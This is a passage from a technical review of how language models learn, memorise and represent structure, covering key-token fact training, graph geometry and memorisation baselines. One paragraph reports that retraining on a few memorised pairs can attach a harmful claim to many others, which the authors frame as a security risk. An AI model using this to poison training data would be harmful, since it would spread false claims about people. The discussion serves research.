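The two studies mostly agree on the facts. Both report that the task is hard for models when the prompt contains only one walk and a few example pairs. Their theoretical claims also conflict less than their titles suggest. Lepori and colleagues define a layout as inert only relative to a context. Demonstrations change the context, so a layout that is inert without them could be deployable once they are added.

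The conflict is over Lepori and colleagues' broader conclusion that representations learned in context are largely "unavailable for solving downstream tasks". Their three-round prompt seems to support it, but that prompt had fewer rounds, longer walks and only three example pairs in each round. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

A model that fails to reuse a structure may still have learned it, because another prompt might get the model to use it. The closed models' results support this possibility, since those models extracted useful information from the order of very short walks. But the demonstrations come before the final walk, so they may change how a model processes that walk and lead it to build a structure it would not otherwise have built.

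To show that a model already had the layout and merely needed prompting, researchers would need one model whose layout stays the same while its use of the walk improves. So far, these two findings come from different models. The Qwen3 models had much the same layout throughout, but most of their improvement came from elimination. The closed models made real use of the walk, but only the companies that own them can examine their hidden states. In the smaller models, the layout may also be a by-product of copying, with no mechanism for reading two steps across it.

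Models can use some structures that appear during a prompt. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B descriptions of everyday objects with their names, then asked it to name an object from a new description. Accuracy rose from 74.6% with one example to 88.0% with 24. They found a set of directions that the middle and later layers shared, then corrupted the descriptions in the examples, which lowered the log-probability of the right answer. Restoring only those directions, at about layer 40 of 80, recovered 91% of the loss. Restoring the same number of random directions recovered far less.

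So the model used these directions to name objects. But it already knew the objects from training, and the examples mainly had to convey the task. By contrast, a fruit's position on a grid exists only in the prompt. Xu and colleagues also tested the directions on the same kind of task that produced them, so their result shows that the representation is deployable, but not that it is flexibly deployable.

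Neither grid study tested a 2026 model with many tokens to reason with. Matsutani and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it low for the closed models and limited replies to 16 tokens. A current model given more tokens could well rebuild the grid in writing, but that would not show whether it can use a layout in its hidden states.

A better test of the hidden layout would adapt Park and colleagues' method of moving a word. On the 4 × 4 grid, six examples leave out two of the eight pairs, and the question asks about one of them. The researcher could move the question word, along the layout directions only, to the position of the first word in the other missing pair. If the model uses the layout to answer, it should then switch to the second word of that pair. It could not choose between the two answers by elimination, because neither appears in the examples. The researcher could run this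 test with and without demonstrations, on an open model large enough to do clearly worse when the walk is shuffled.

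## Memorising with a meaningless token, then giving it a meaning

Unlike information given only in a prompt, what a model learns in training is available in every later prompt. Researchers can also invent the training facts and choose how often the model reads each one. Wu and colleagues did this to test whether a model can use facts learned by rote to answer ordinary questions.

### From "X" to "mother"

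The facts covered five relations, including a person's mother, a book's author and a country's capital. For each relation, GPT-4 invented 100 names, and the researchers randomly paired each one with a suitable name. For example, the invented country Kalindor was given the Polish town of Nowy Targ as its capital. The model could not have known these facts beforehand.

The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Training had two stages:

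1. Memorising. The model read lines such as "Gene Finley X Cody Ross" for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Here X is the key token, which was new to the model and started with a random vector. Each relation had its own key token.
2. Retraining. For one epoch, the model practised answering a meaningful prompt, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for 50 of the 100 facts in each relation. It never saw the other 50 facts in this form.

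The researchers then asked the model about the facts in ten new wordings and counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the model's continuation. Accuracy was 0.36 after memorising and 0.76 after retraining. Seven other models, with up to about 14 billion parameters, also improved.

Wu and colleagues describe 0.76 as the accuracy on unseen facts, but a table in their appendix shows that they scored all 100 facts, including the 50 used in retraining. Even if the model got all 50 of those right, it must have scored at least 0.53 on the other 50. They also measured the average probability of the right answer on the held-out facts alone. It rose from 0.18 to 0.79 with the wording used in retraining, and from about zero to 0.17 with new wordings. So the model learned to answer questions about facts it had seen only with the key token, but it was much less confident when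 the wording was new.

Changing the amount of retraining shows where the difficulty lay. Wu and colleagues report these accuracies on new wordings:

| Facts per relation in retraining | 1 wording | 2 wordings | 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Ten facts in two wordings worked better than 100 facts in one. In the bottom row, the model had practised every fact, so its remaining errors came from unfamiliar wordings.

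Training on even one fact could be enough for the model to answer new wordings. After memorising 100 book–author pairs for 20 epochs, the model was trained for eight epochs on a single pair in a single wording. It then scored 0.76 on new wordings.

Memorising for longer also helped, even though the model could already complete every author fact from the key token after six epochs. Continuing to 20 epochs before retraining on 50 facts raised the average probability of the right answer, in new wordings, from 0.41 to 0.69.

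Memorising with the key token also worked better than using a meaningful prompt from the start, at least when there was only one wording. With roughly the same amount of training text, the two-stage method scored 0.76 and direct training 0.52. This is good evidence that rote learning need not stop a model from using facts flexibly later. It is less clear what the model learned about the key token.

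### A relation or just a partner?

Wu and colleagues conclude that retraining gave the key token the meaning of the relation, such as "mother". But Gene Finley had only one memorised partner, Cody Ross. A model could answer correctly by giving the partner of whoever the question named, without connecting X to motherhood. It would already understand the question from its earlier training, and a single example could teach it to answer this way.

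The model did tend to do this. After memorising, it produced the right partner every time it was given a name alone, even though the partner was very unlikely to be the next word, so it presumably wrote the key token first. The same tendency may explain some of the 0.36 accuracy before retraining, because many of the test questions end with the name, as in "Who wrote Symphony of the Forsaken?"

As a control, the researchers followed each name with small talk about the weekend, the weather or a favourite colour. The probability of the partner coming next stayed near zero, which they take as confirmation that the model had learned the relation. But when they counted the partner anywhere in the continuation, as in the main test, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.26. Retraining evidently made the model more likely to name the partner even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

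Small talk is also too easy a control, because it does not ask for a name. A better control, based on Wu and colleagues' own definition of generalisation, is to ask about a different relation. If the model had learned that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother, it should not give the same name when asked who taught Gene Finley.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues had a model memorise facts such as "A is the mother of B", then retrained it on half of the pairs with a prompt about who A was abusing. The model began to answer this prompt with B's name for the other half too, while still answering the original question. They present this as a security risk, because someone could attach a harmful claim to many memorised facts by retraining on a few. The result also suggests that the model had stored pairs that could be used for almost any relation.

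The key token matters. When the model memorised bare pairs, such as "Gene Finley Cody Ross", retraining only slightly raised the probability of the right answer in the practised wording and did not help with new wordings. Wu and colleagues think the token is needed to represent the relation. It could instead be a general cue to recall the partner, which retraining then connects to the end of a question. Using the same key token for all five relations would test this. If retraining still worked as well, the token would not need to stand for any particular relation.

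The best evidence that the model linked the token to the questions comes from facts it memorised after retraining. The researchers had it memorise 100 new facts per relation with the same key tokens. When asked meaningful questions about these facts, the model gave the right answers high probabilities, although none of the facts had ever appeared with a question. It must have learned a general way to use questions to retrieve facts stored under the token.

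Testing whether that route depends on the relation would require giving each person two partners of the same kind. The model could memorise "Gene Finley X Cody Ross" for a mother and "Gene Finley Y Dana Holt" for a teacher, then practise the question about mothers for a few other people. A model that had learned only to name a partner would answer "Cody Ross" about half the time when asked for Gene Finley's mother, while one that had linked the question to X would do so reliably.

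### Other languages, reversed facts and two steps

After retraining in English, the model also answered questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, as long as the names stayed in English. When the researchers translated the names, it could not recall the facts. The model could understand the questions because of its earlier training, but the facts remained tied to the strings it had memorised.

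Reversing a fact was harder. The model memorised mother-child pairs with the mother first, then practised the reverse, "B is the child of A", on 50 of them. On the other 50, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.26. This is better than the 0.01 that Wu and colleagues report for ordinary fine-tuning, but a model given the fact in its prompt scored 1.00.

Another experiment tested whether the model could combine two facts. If A is the mother of B, and B was educated at C, then A's child was educated at C. Without a separate memorising stage, the model scored 0.14. Memorising the mothers first for 5, 10 or 15 epochs made no difference, but 20 epochs raised the score to 0.36. On a multiple-choice version with 100 options, the score was 0.16 after both 15 and 20 epochs. A jump at one setting on only one of the two measures is weak evidence that memorising improves reasoning. With both facts in the prompt,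 the model scored 0.95.

### What the clusters show

Wu and colleagues calculated a cluster score for prompts such as "Gene Finley X". The score is higher when prompts about the same relation are more alike than other prompts. It was 0.058 before training, 0.116 after two epochs of memorising, 0.191 after 20, and 0.258 after retraining. They conclude that the model organised the facts by relation as it memorised them, and that retraining strengthened this organisation.

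The clusters that formed during memorising can't reflect knowledge of motherhood, because the pairs were random and nothing in "Gene Finley X Cody Ross" indicates whether X means "mother", "teacher" or "dentist". But the prompts in each cluster shared a final token, and they also started with the same kind of name and led to the same kind of answer. The researchers measured the last layer, where the hidden state is used to predict the next token. Hidden states for prompts that call for a town should therefore differ from those for prompts that call for a person, even if the model has learned nothing else about the relation.

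They also compared the key-token prompts with meaningful ones, using cosine similarity:

| Compared with | After memorising | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Wording used in retraining | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| New wordings | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Small talk | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rise from 0.58 to 0.71, with no change for small talk, fits the idea that the key token had taken on the meaning of the questions. However, the similarity to the retraining wording was already 0.87 before the model could have connected the two. This may be because the basic wordings, such as "The capital of Kalindor is", stop just before the answer, as the key-token prompts do. Most of the new wordings are full questions. Retraining taught the model to answer immediately, which could make its hidden states at the end of a question more like those at the key token. Small talk does not call for that kind of answer, so its similarity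 would not change.

To test the clusters, the researchers could mix several relations under each key token. To test the similarities, they could again use mothers and teachers, because both relations link one person to another. After retraining on the question about mothers, the key token for mothers should become more similar to new wordings of that question than to questions about teachers. If it became equally similar to both, the model would have learned only that a person's name comes next.

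### Memorised links can form a map

Even if a model organised its facts by more than shared tokens and kinds of answer, it could still be memorising them, because memorising can itself produce an orderly arrangement. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models from scratch on graphs in which each node was a token (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025).

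In the main task, the graph is like a railway network with many lines running out from one central station. Every line has the same number of stops, and no two lines meet again after leaving the centre. The model memorised the network one link at a time by predicting a neighbour of each station, in both directions. It also practised a harder task, in which it was given the last stop on a line and had to produce the whole route from the centre to that stop.

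The first stop on the route is the hardest, because the model has to choose among all the lines. Each later stop follows from the one before. The researchers therefore made a version of the task that trained the model only on the first stop, using 75% of the lines, and tested it on the rest. The model had seen every link on the test lines, but never a line's first and last stops together. On networks of up to 50,000 stations, accuracy on these lines was as high as 100%. Both transformers and Mamba, a design that does not use attention, could do this.

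A model that stored only a list of links would have to trace the line back one station at a time, for up to ten steps, before producing any output. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this should be extremely hard to learn, because training doesn't reward getting only some of the steps right. The problem would be much easier if all the stations on a line had similar vectors, because the model could choose the station next to the centre whose vector was closest to the last stop's.

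The vectors did have this arrangement, with a line's last stop closer to its own first stop than to the first stops of other lines. The pattern also appeared in models trained only on separate links, with no routes. When the researchers then trained these models to give the first stop, they did well on unseen lines. When the researchers instead froze the vectors so that no arrangement could form, models failed at the route task. Freezing the vectors restricts training in other ways too, but the result supports the idea that the arrangement made the task learnable.

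### How a list of links becomes an arrangement

Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare two ways to store links. If Φ(u) is the vector for node u, the model's score for v as a neighbour of u could be:

look-up: score = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric: score = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In the look-up version, the vectors are arbitrary labels and the matrix W contains the list of links. The geometric version has no separate list, so the positions of the vectors have to encode the links.

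The corridor of coffee, epoch, tea and age makes the difference clear. Its three links can be written as a 4 × 4 table A, with 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. This table has two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, 1.618 and 0.618. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives every room two coordinates: coffee (0.47, 0.47), epoch (0.77, 0.29), tea (0.77, −0.29) and age (0.47, −0.47). The scores are then:

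| Pairs | Steps apart | Look-up score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee–epoch, epoch–tea, tea–age | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| coffee–tea, epoch–age | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| coffee–age | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The look-up scores are the same for rooms two steps apart and rooms three steps apart, but the geometric scores differ. The second coordinate also puts the rooms in order, although the calculation used only the three links. The geometric scores reflect longer distances because the entries of A², A³ and so on count routes of two, three or more steps, and the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues also dominate these powers.

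Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that very simple networks, with no layers between the input and output vectors, settle on a few leading eigenvectors of this kind, even when the vectors are long enough to store every detail of the graph. They suspect that deeper networks mix such a geometry with look-up. This would fit the transformers' arrangements, which were less tidy than those of the simple networks.

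They could not explain why deeper networks prefer the geometry. On small graphs, look-up storage formed within two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The networks were also able to use look-up, since they could still memorise the links of these graphs when their vectors were frozen. Compactness doesn't clearly explain the preference either, because for sparse graphs such as the railway network, look-up is at most about twice as complex as the geometry by the measures they used, and sometimes no more complex.

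An arrangement can also be hard to recognise. In some networks, the vectors for neighbouring nodes were far apart and the vectors for nodes two steps apart were close together, so the vectors zigzagged along a path. This comes from eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, which help stop a network from predicting that a node is its own neighbour. The zigzag would score badly on Dirichlet energy even though the vectors encoded the graph. It usually disappeared when the researchers added links from each node to itself.

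### Orderly geometry and memorisation

In the railway network, nobody could work out a missing link from the others, because the station labels are arbitrary and nothing about one line indicates which stations are on another. The model had to memorise every link, and it still developed an orderly arrangement. So finding such an arrangement in a language model does not show that it has learned a rule instead of memorising.

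The arrangement was still useful, because it let the models answer questions about routes they had never seen. A model can therefore memorise links and, in doing so, build a structure that works for other questions. Testers can check whether it has a map by holding out routes, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues did. To check whether it has learned a rule for which links exist, they have to hold out links in a graph that follows such a rule.

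The models were small or mid-sized and trained on artificial graphs, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the findings extend to natural language. They also say look-up is enough to explain how models remember unconnected facts. Wu and colleagues' facts were mostly unconnected pairs, so their clusters may come more from the shared key tokens than from a map of this kind.

Similar arrangements do appear in ordinary language, where they can come from simple counts of how often words appear near each other. Language models represent the months as a circle and historical years as a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) showed that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them, and proved that this pattern produces a circle in models that learn only from such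 counts. The predicted shapes closely matched those in large language models.

The months still formed a circle at moderate vector sizes even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. Many other words vary in use with the time of year, and their links to each month were enough to keep the months in order. This makes held-out tests on ordinary text harder to design, because removing every direct statement of a relation may leave plenty of indirect evidence for it.

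A model's mistakes might help distinguish the two kinds of storage. In the corridor, the geometric method gives coffee and tea a score of 0.22 although they were never linked, while the look-up method gives them zero. If a model stores links geometrically, its wrong answers should often be nodes two steps away. If it uses a look-up table with arbitrary labels, those nodes should be no more likely than other wrong answers.

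## Separating memorised strings from learned grammar during training

The railway networks and most of the key-token facts had no rule from which a model could work out a missing link, so it had to memorise every one. Ordinary text mixes rules with particulars, so a model that gives a high probability to a sentence from its training data may have learned the grammar, stored the sentence, or done some of each. Researchers can separate the two in an artificial language because they wrote its rules and can calculate the best score a model could get from the rules alone. Any better score has to come from memory of particular strings. They can't do this with enciphered English, because it keeps most of the statistics of English, which nobody knows exactly.

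These scores are usually in bits. A string that a model gives probability p scores −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits, and fewer bits mean a better prediction. No rule can predict a fair coin at less than one bit per toss on average, so if a model averages only half a bit per toss on one long sequence, it must have stored something about that sequence.

### Random strings

The simplest artificial language has no grammar. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models on the same random string for 100 epochs. Most strings were 1,024 letters long, drawn from alphabets of 2 to 26 letters.

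Most models went through two phases. In the guessing phase, they learned which letters the string contained but not their order. Accuracy rose to the level of random guessing, 1 in 26 for the largest alphabet, and stayed there for a while. In the memorising phase, they learned the letter at each position, and accuracy climbed towards 100%. Pythia-1B entered this phase after about eight epochs.

Llama 2 13B seemed to skip the guessing phase. It could infer the alphabet from about 100 letters of the string, so it guessed at the chance level for that alphabet before any training. When the researchers replaced the Latin letters with unrelated tokens, the guessing phase returned. A fair baseline therefore has to include whatever the model can learn from the prompt.

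The models took longer to memorise strings that were easier to guess. A random string of 1,024 letters contains 1,024 bits if it uses two letters and about 4,800 if it uses 26, yet the models memorised the second kind faster. This may be because a few letters are enough to identify a position in the string when the alphabet is large. An alphabet of 26 gives 17,576 three-letter combinations, so most occur at most once in the string, while an alphabet of two gives only eight. But Speicher and colleagues found that making short stretches more predictive did not by itself make a string easier to memorise.

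The models could recall most letters in a string from the short stretch just before each one, even when random letters replaced everything earlier. They were less accurate when a single repeated letter replaced the earlier text instead. So a model can have memorised a string and still fail to produce it when given an unsuitable prompt.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) later measured how much a model can store. For *How much do language models memorize?*, they trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. To calculate how much a model had stored, they took the total bits in the dataset and subtracted the bits still needed to encode it using the trained model. This amount grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single weight). At that rate, a model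 with a million parameters could store about 5,100 sequences.

This figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter, using random labels and its own family of transformers. Both figures describe how much the networks stored through training, so neither is an upper limit on what such networks could hold.

### When does one string count as memorised?

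If a model reproduces a long random string without seeing it in the prompt, it must have memorised it. A string that follows rules needs a more careful definition. Carlini and colleagues (2019) counted a string as memorised if a model, given the first half, produced the second. Morris and colleagues object that a model can complete a sum it has never seen, or write "cat" a thousand times on request. They instead compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

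memorised bits = log₂( max(p_model, p_reference) ÷ p_reference )

If the reference gives a string a probability of 1/1,000 and the model gives it 1/8, the model has memorised about 7 bits of it. If the model's probability is no higher than the reference's, the model has memorised zero bits.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, train the model twice, once with the string and once without it. They compare three definitions, using the model's loss on the string, a measure of error for which lower is better:

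- Recollection: the loss falls below a fixed threshold, such as 0.2.
- Counterfactual memorisation: the loss is lower than it is after the same number of epochs without the string.
- Contextual memorisation: the loss is lower than the best that training without the string ever achieves.

The following losses are invented to show how the definitions can disagree:

| Epoch | Loss, string included | Loss, string left out | Definitions met |
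|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | None |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Counterfactual |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Counterfactual, contextual |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.60 | All three |

At epoch 4, the model already benefits from having seen the string, but it could have reached a loss below 0.60 by training longer on the other strings alone. At epoch 6, its loss is lower than the other strings alone could have made it. The loss in the third column rises at the end because the model has begun to memorise those other strings. The contextual score is how far the model's loss falls below the best loss without the string, divided by that best loss. At epoch 8, it is (0.50 − 0.15)/0.50 = 0.7.

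Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models, with 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, on ten artificial languages. The grammars build strings through several levels of rules with fixed probabilities. In one grammar, a symbol usually becomes "6 5" but occasionally "6 4 5". The researchers trained the models on 16 to 1,024 strings for 50 epochs and measured learning by the average loss on 1,024 unseen strings. Retraining a model without each training string would have taken too much compute, so in most experiments they used unseen strings of similar frequency to estimate what the loss on a string would be without training on it.

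The order in which strings counted as memorised depended on the definition used. In one language, Mistral 7B met the recollection threshold for a common string at epoch 6, a less common one at epoch 10 and a rare one at epoch 12. The other two definitions gave the reverse order, because common strings use common rules. The model can learn those rules from the rest of the data, so it has to predict a common string very well before memory is needed to explain its success. The order also varied between languages.

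The model had already memorised some strings by the time it predicted unseen ones best. By the contextual and counterfactual definitions, it had memorised nearly all the training strings in a highly varied language and a sizeable share in a more repetitive one. By the recollection definition, with a threshold of 0.2, it had memorised none in the varied language and nearly all in the repetitive one. The result from a fixed threshold evidently depends heavily on how predictable the language is. Larger training sets improved learning and reduced contextual memorisation but increased recollection.

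The results of Ghosh and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that learning without memorising is "infeasible" in language models. They counted a string as memorised however small its advantage, and they trained on small datasets many times over. They reduced memorisation by temporarily dropping the strings with the lowest loss from training, which also made the model's performance on unseen strings more even. Another training method might reduce memorisation further.

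Comparing training with and without a string can also make learning look like memorising. Adding one string lowered the loss on unseen strings with a similar structure, so the model had learned something reusable from it. If a string contains the only example of a rare rule, a model that learns the rule will do better on that string, and the improvement will count as memorisation. A baseline calculated from the grammar avoids this problem.

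### How much can the grammar explain?

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, calculated such a baseline for a language of 60 tokens, with ten in each of six categories called A, B, C, D, E and U. Every string has one token from each of A to E, in that order, with a U token at the beginning or the end. The A to E tokens can be combined in 100,000 ways, and each combination can take any of ten U tokens in either position, which makes 2 million grammatical strings.

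Three small transformers trained on a million of these strings to predict the next token. The strings covered 50,000 of the combinations in all their forms, and the held-out strings used other combinations of the same tokens. The transformers had one, two and four layers and vectors of 8, 32 and 64 numbers. Each trained for a million steps, or 128 epochs.

A network that has learned nothing gives all 60 tokens the same probability at all six positions. One that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in the training data, gives all 2 million grammatical strings the same probability:

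nothing learned: 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

full knowledge of the grammar: log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits

Wang and colleagues set the first baseline to 0, which puts the second at 20.93 − 35.44 = −14.51. As a network learns the grammar, its value moves from 0 towards −14.51 on both familiar and held-out strings.

If familiar strings average less than −14.51, the network must have memorised something about which strings were in its training data. Its probabilities for all possible strings add up to one, so it can give some grammatical strings more than an equal share only by giving others less. The grammar provides no reason to favour any of them, and the researchers chose the training combinations at random, so a string's form doesn't indicate whether it was in the training data. A network might favour a few familiar strings by luck, but luck would roughly even out over the 4,096 familiar combinations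 in the test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that familiar strings average −20 bits and held-out strings −14:

string-specific memory = −14.51 − (−20) = 5.49 bits

The network gives a typical familiar string about 45 times the probability that the grammar justifies, a difference of about 5.5 bits. Held-out strings score 0.51 bits below the grammar baseline, so the network predicts new strings slightly worse than perfect knowledge of the grammar would allow. Subtracting the held-out score from the familiar score would give 6 bits and overstate memorisation, because the result would include that shortfall.

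Memorisation could not have reached 5.49 bits in the real experiment. The training data contained half of all the grammatical strings, so even a perfect memoriser would have to spread its probability over one million strings instead of two million. That saves exactly one bit and gives a score of −15.51. The invented scores would be possible only with a training set of at most about 13,000 strings, because the probabilities of the strings in a larger set would add up to more than 1.

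In the real networks, the scores for familiar and held-out strings first fell together towards −14.51. Both scores then stayed near that baseline in the smallest network. In the middle network, the familiar score fell below the baseline while the held-out score gradually rose above it. The split was wider in the largest network, where the held-out score rose sharply. Memory could improve the familiar score by at most one bit, so any gap beyond that must come from worse predictions on held-out strings.

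Wang and colleagues also compared each held-out string with a sample of strings the networks had seen in training. Early in training, the networks gave the familiar string the higher probability about half the time, so having seen a string made little difference. By the end, the figure was modestly above 50% for the smallest network, about 88% for the middle one and close to 100% for the largest.

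Storage capacity would explain the effect of network size. Storing which half of the 100,000 combinations appeared in training takes about 100,000 bits. The three networks have roughly 1,900, 30,000 and 208,000 parameters, calculated from their dimensions. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could hold about 7,000, 106,000 and 750,000 bits, so the two larger networks would have enough room. At 0.78 bits per parameter, only the largest would.

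Wang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Morris and colleagues, who say that models memorise until they reach capacity and only then begin to generalise. The two accounts conflict less than this suggests, because Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed individual networks through training. A network could learn the grammar first and then use its remaining capacity to memorise strings.

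The new language also makes the grammar especially easy to learn first, because in each epoch a network sees each token 100,000 times but each five-token combination only 20 times. If there were fewer combinations, each repeated more often, memorisation might start much earlier.

### What happens to the vectors

The geometry comes from a separate experiment with a different grammar. Its 250 tokens are divided equally into five categories, M, N, P, Q and U. An M token is always followed by an N token, and a P token by a Q token. U tokens fill the rest of each five-token string. Every possible M–N and P–Q pair occurs once in the full dataset, so the pairs in the held-out strings do not appear in the training data.

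Wang and colleagues averaged the starting vectors of the M tokens, before the first layer, and did the same for the P tokens. They then took 200 evenly spaced points on the line between the two averages, fed each point to the network as if it were a token, and measured the total probability of N tokens and of Q tokens coming next. No token in the training data has these vectors, so the network could not have stored an answer for them.

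| Network | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, vectors of 8 numbers | Smooth change from N to Q along the line by step 550 | Stable to the end of the run at step 5,000 |
| 4 layers, vectors of 32 numbers | Visible by step 400, strong by step 700 | Weaker, but still present at step 500,000 |
| 4 layers, vectors of 128 numbers | Present by step 300 | Weaker by step 76,000, then lost |

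In the main run of the largest network, even the centre of the M tokens eventually stopped predicting N, although real M tokens still did. Wang and colleagues conclude that memorisation leaves only the tokens' exact positions meaningful. This may go too far, because they tested just one line. The average of 50 scattered vectors can be far from all of them, so the network might fail at the centre but still predict N at points close to each M token. Testing points a small step away from individual M tokens would show whether it does.

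The predictions after real M tokens are also a weak test of generalisation. The researchers added up the probabilities of all 50 N tokens, about 40 of which had followed each M token in training. A network that had memorised only those pairs could score close to 1.

In both experiments, structure appears early and larger networks lose more of it later. But Wang and colleagues did not measure the geometry and the bits in the same network, so it is unclear whether the arrangement breaks down when the curves for familiar and held-out strings separate. Geometry and memorisation were also related differently in the railway networks, where memorising links created an orderly arrangement because the links determined which stations belonged together. In this case, the network was memorising random combinations, which gave it no reason to keep similar tokens together.

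### Ordinary text has no known baseline

Nobody can calculate the true probability of an English sentence, so Morris and colleagues had to use another model as the reference. Measured memorisation fell as the training set grew when the reference was a model of the same size trained on all the data, but it rose and then fell when the reference was the model that best predicted the evaluation text.

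The comparison can miss memorisation if the reference model has memorised the same text. Ghosh and colleagues took 10,000 strings that earlier research had classed as memorised by Pythia-1B and tested them on OLMo-1B, which had trained on a different collection. OLMo matched or beat Pythia's accuracy on 38.5% of them. They conclude that these strings are predictable from context. That is reasonable for one of their examples, a list of consecutive dates. But their examples also include a software licence and a passage from the Book of Acts, which are probably common in both collections, so both models may have memorised them.

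Near-duplicates make it hard to tell which text is unseen. Morris and colleagues started with a dataset that others had already deduplicated, but after they cut the text into 64-token sequences, 1–2% of the sequences were duplicates. They removed these exact copies. Near-copies, such as a licence with a different name in it or a quotation with a changed word, are harder to find. If the held-out text contains near-copies of the training text, the model will do well on it partly from memory. The gap between its performance on familiar and held-out text will then shrink, and researchers may mistake some memorisation for generalisation.

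Wang and colleagues' language also contains many near-duplicates. Changing one token in a held-out combination can produce 45 others, about half of which were in the training data. This does not affect the −14.51 baseline, because it is calculated from the grammar rather than from the model's performance on held-out strings. Ordinary text has no fully known grammar from which to calculate such a baseline.

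Reproducing a training string exactly does not prove that a model memorised it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large datasets without duplicates, the models completed training sequences about as often as unseen ones, so memorisation was not needed to explain the correct completions.

Planting random strings in ordinary text can provide a known baseline. Speicher and colleagues did this with Wikipedia text and found the same dynamics as before, though the models memorised more slowly when more ordinary text surrounded the strings. The method measures memory of the planted strings precisely, but it may not show how readily a model memorises ordinary prose. How fast the models memorised a random string depended on how predictable its letters were, and Speicher and colleagues say it is unclear how to estimate that predictability for natural text.

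## What behaviour, geometry and interventions can each establish

People who say that a model has learned the structure of a task can mean four things. One is that the model generalises, giving right answers on items it has not seen. Another is that the structure is readable, so that a probe or plot can recover it from the hidden states. A third is that the structure is causal, so that changing it changes the model's answers in the expected way. The fourth is that the structure is transferable, so that the model can also use it for a different kind of task. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, the small transformers that Gibson and colleagues trained on a few Markov chains had a readable summary of each chain but failed on new chains.

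### Right answers on new items

Yetman says that Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) treated flexible behaviour as a sign that a system has representations, internal states that stand for features of its surroundings or input. Zimmerman and colleagues' tests with invented languages also relied on behaviour alone.

Yetman's objection uses the example of Maha, who is driving home by a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children. She has never driven to the school from there, but she arrives home with them. This doesn't prove that she used a map, because she may have tried every street, or turned right at each junction out of habit in a city where that happens to work. Failure wouldn't have proved that she had no map either, because roadworks might have blocked every route.

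More tests can help. Closing one of the right turns would make the habit fail, and timing the journey might reveal a search of every street. But Yetman points out that no behaviour is robust in all conditions, so a tester has to decide which conditions matter for the question.

Sometimes more tests of the same kind can't help. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two systems of on/off units that update in steps and sometimes make errors. The first is a recurrent network, which means its connections form loops. Each of its four units takes input from the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain.

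After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 of the recurrent network have each combined unit 1's starting value with those of two other units. When unit 1 combines their results at the next step, the starting values of units 2, 3 and 4 each appear twice and cancel out, leaving only unit 1's own starting value. In the chain, unit 3 gets a copy of a copy of the same value. With the error rates the researchers chose, the output matches the input about 58% of the time in both systems, so no number of these trials can distinguish them.

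Recording a single unit halfway through can. After one step, unit 2 in the recurrent network depends on the starting values of units 1, 3 and 4, but in the chain it depends only on unit 1. If the experimenter varies all the starting values, about 17 recordings of this unit give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. He and colleagues give a general lower limit for such experiments:

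average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ D

Here α is the accepted chance of making a false claim, and D is the average evidence per trial against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. For α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3. D is about 0.17 for the recorded unit, which gives the 17 trials. D is zero for the output, so no number of trials would be enough.

The systems match at only one delay. Reading the output at other times can tell them apart, much as Block's table would fail in a conversation longer than an hour.

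Ordinary training can also produce models that reach similar scores through different mechanisms. A study by He and colleagues compared six language models of the same design on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John visit a store and John hands someone a drink, so the right next word is "Mary". All six models scored between 98.9% and 99.8%. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a prompt with a different answer, and counted the set as sufficient if the model switched to that answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while the other five models, trained from different random seeds, each needed two.

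These counts depend on the threshold. When the researchers raised it to 95%, some of the five needed three heads. If a set of heads improves from 89% to 91%, the count changes even though the set's role has hardly changed. Different counts are therefore weaker evidence of different mechanisms than the recurrent network and the chain are.

### Structure that a probe can read

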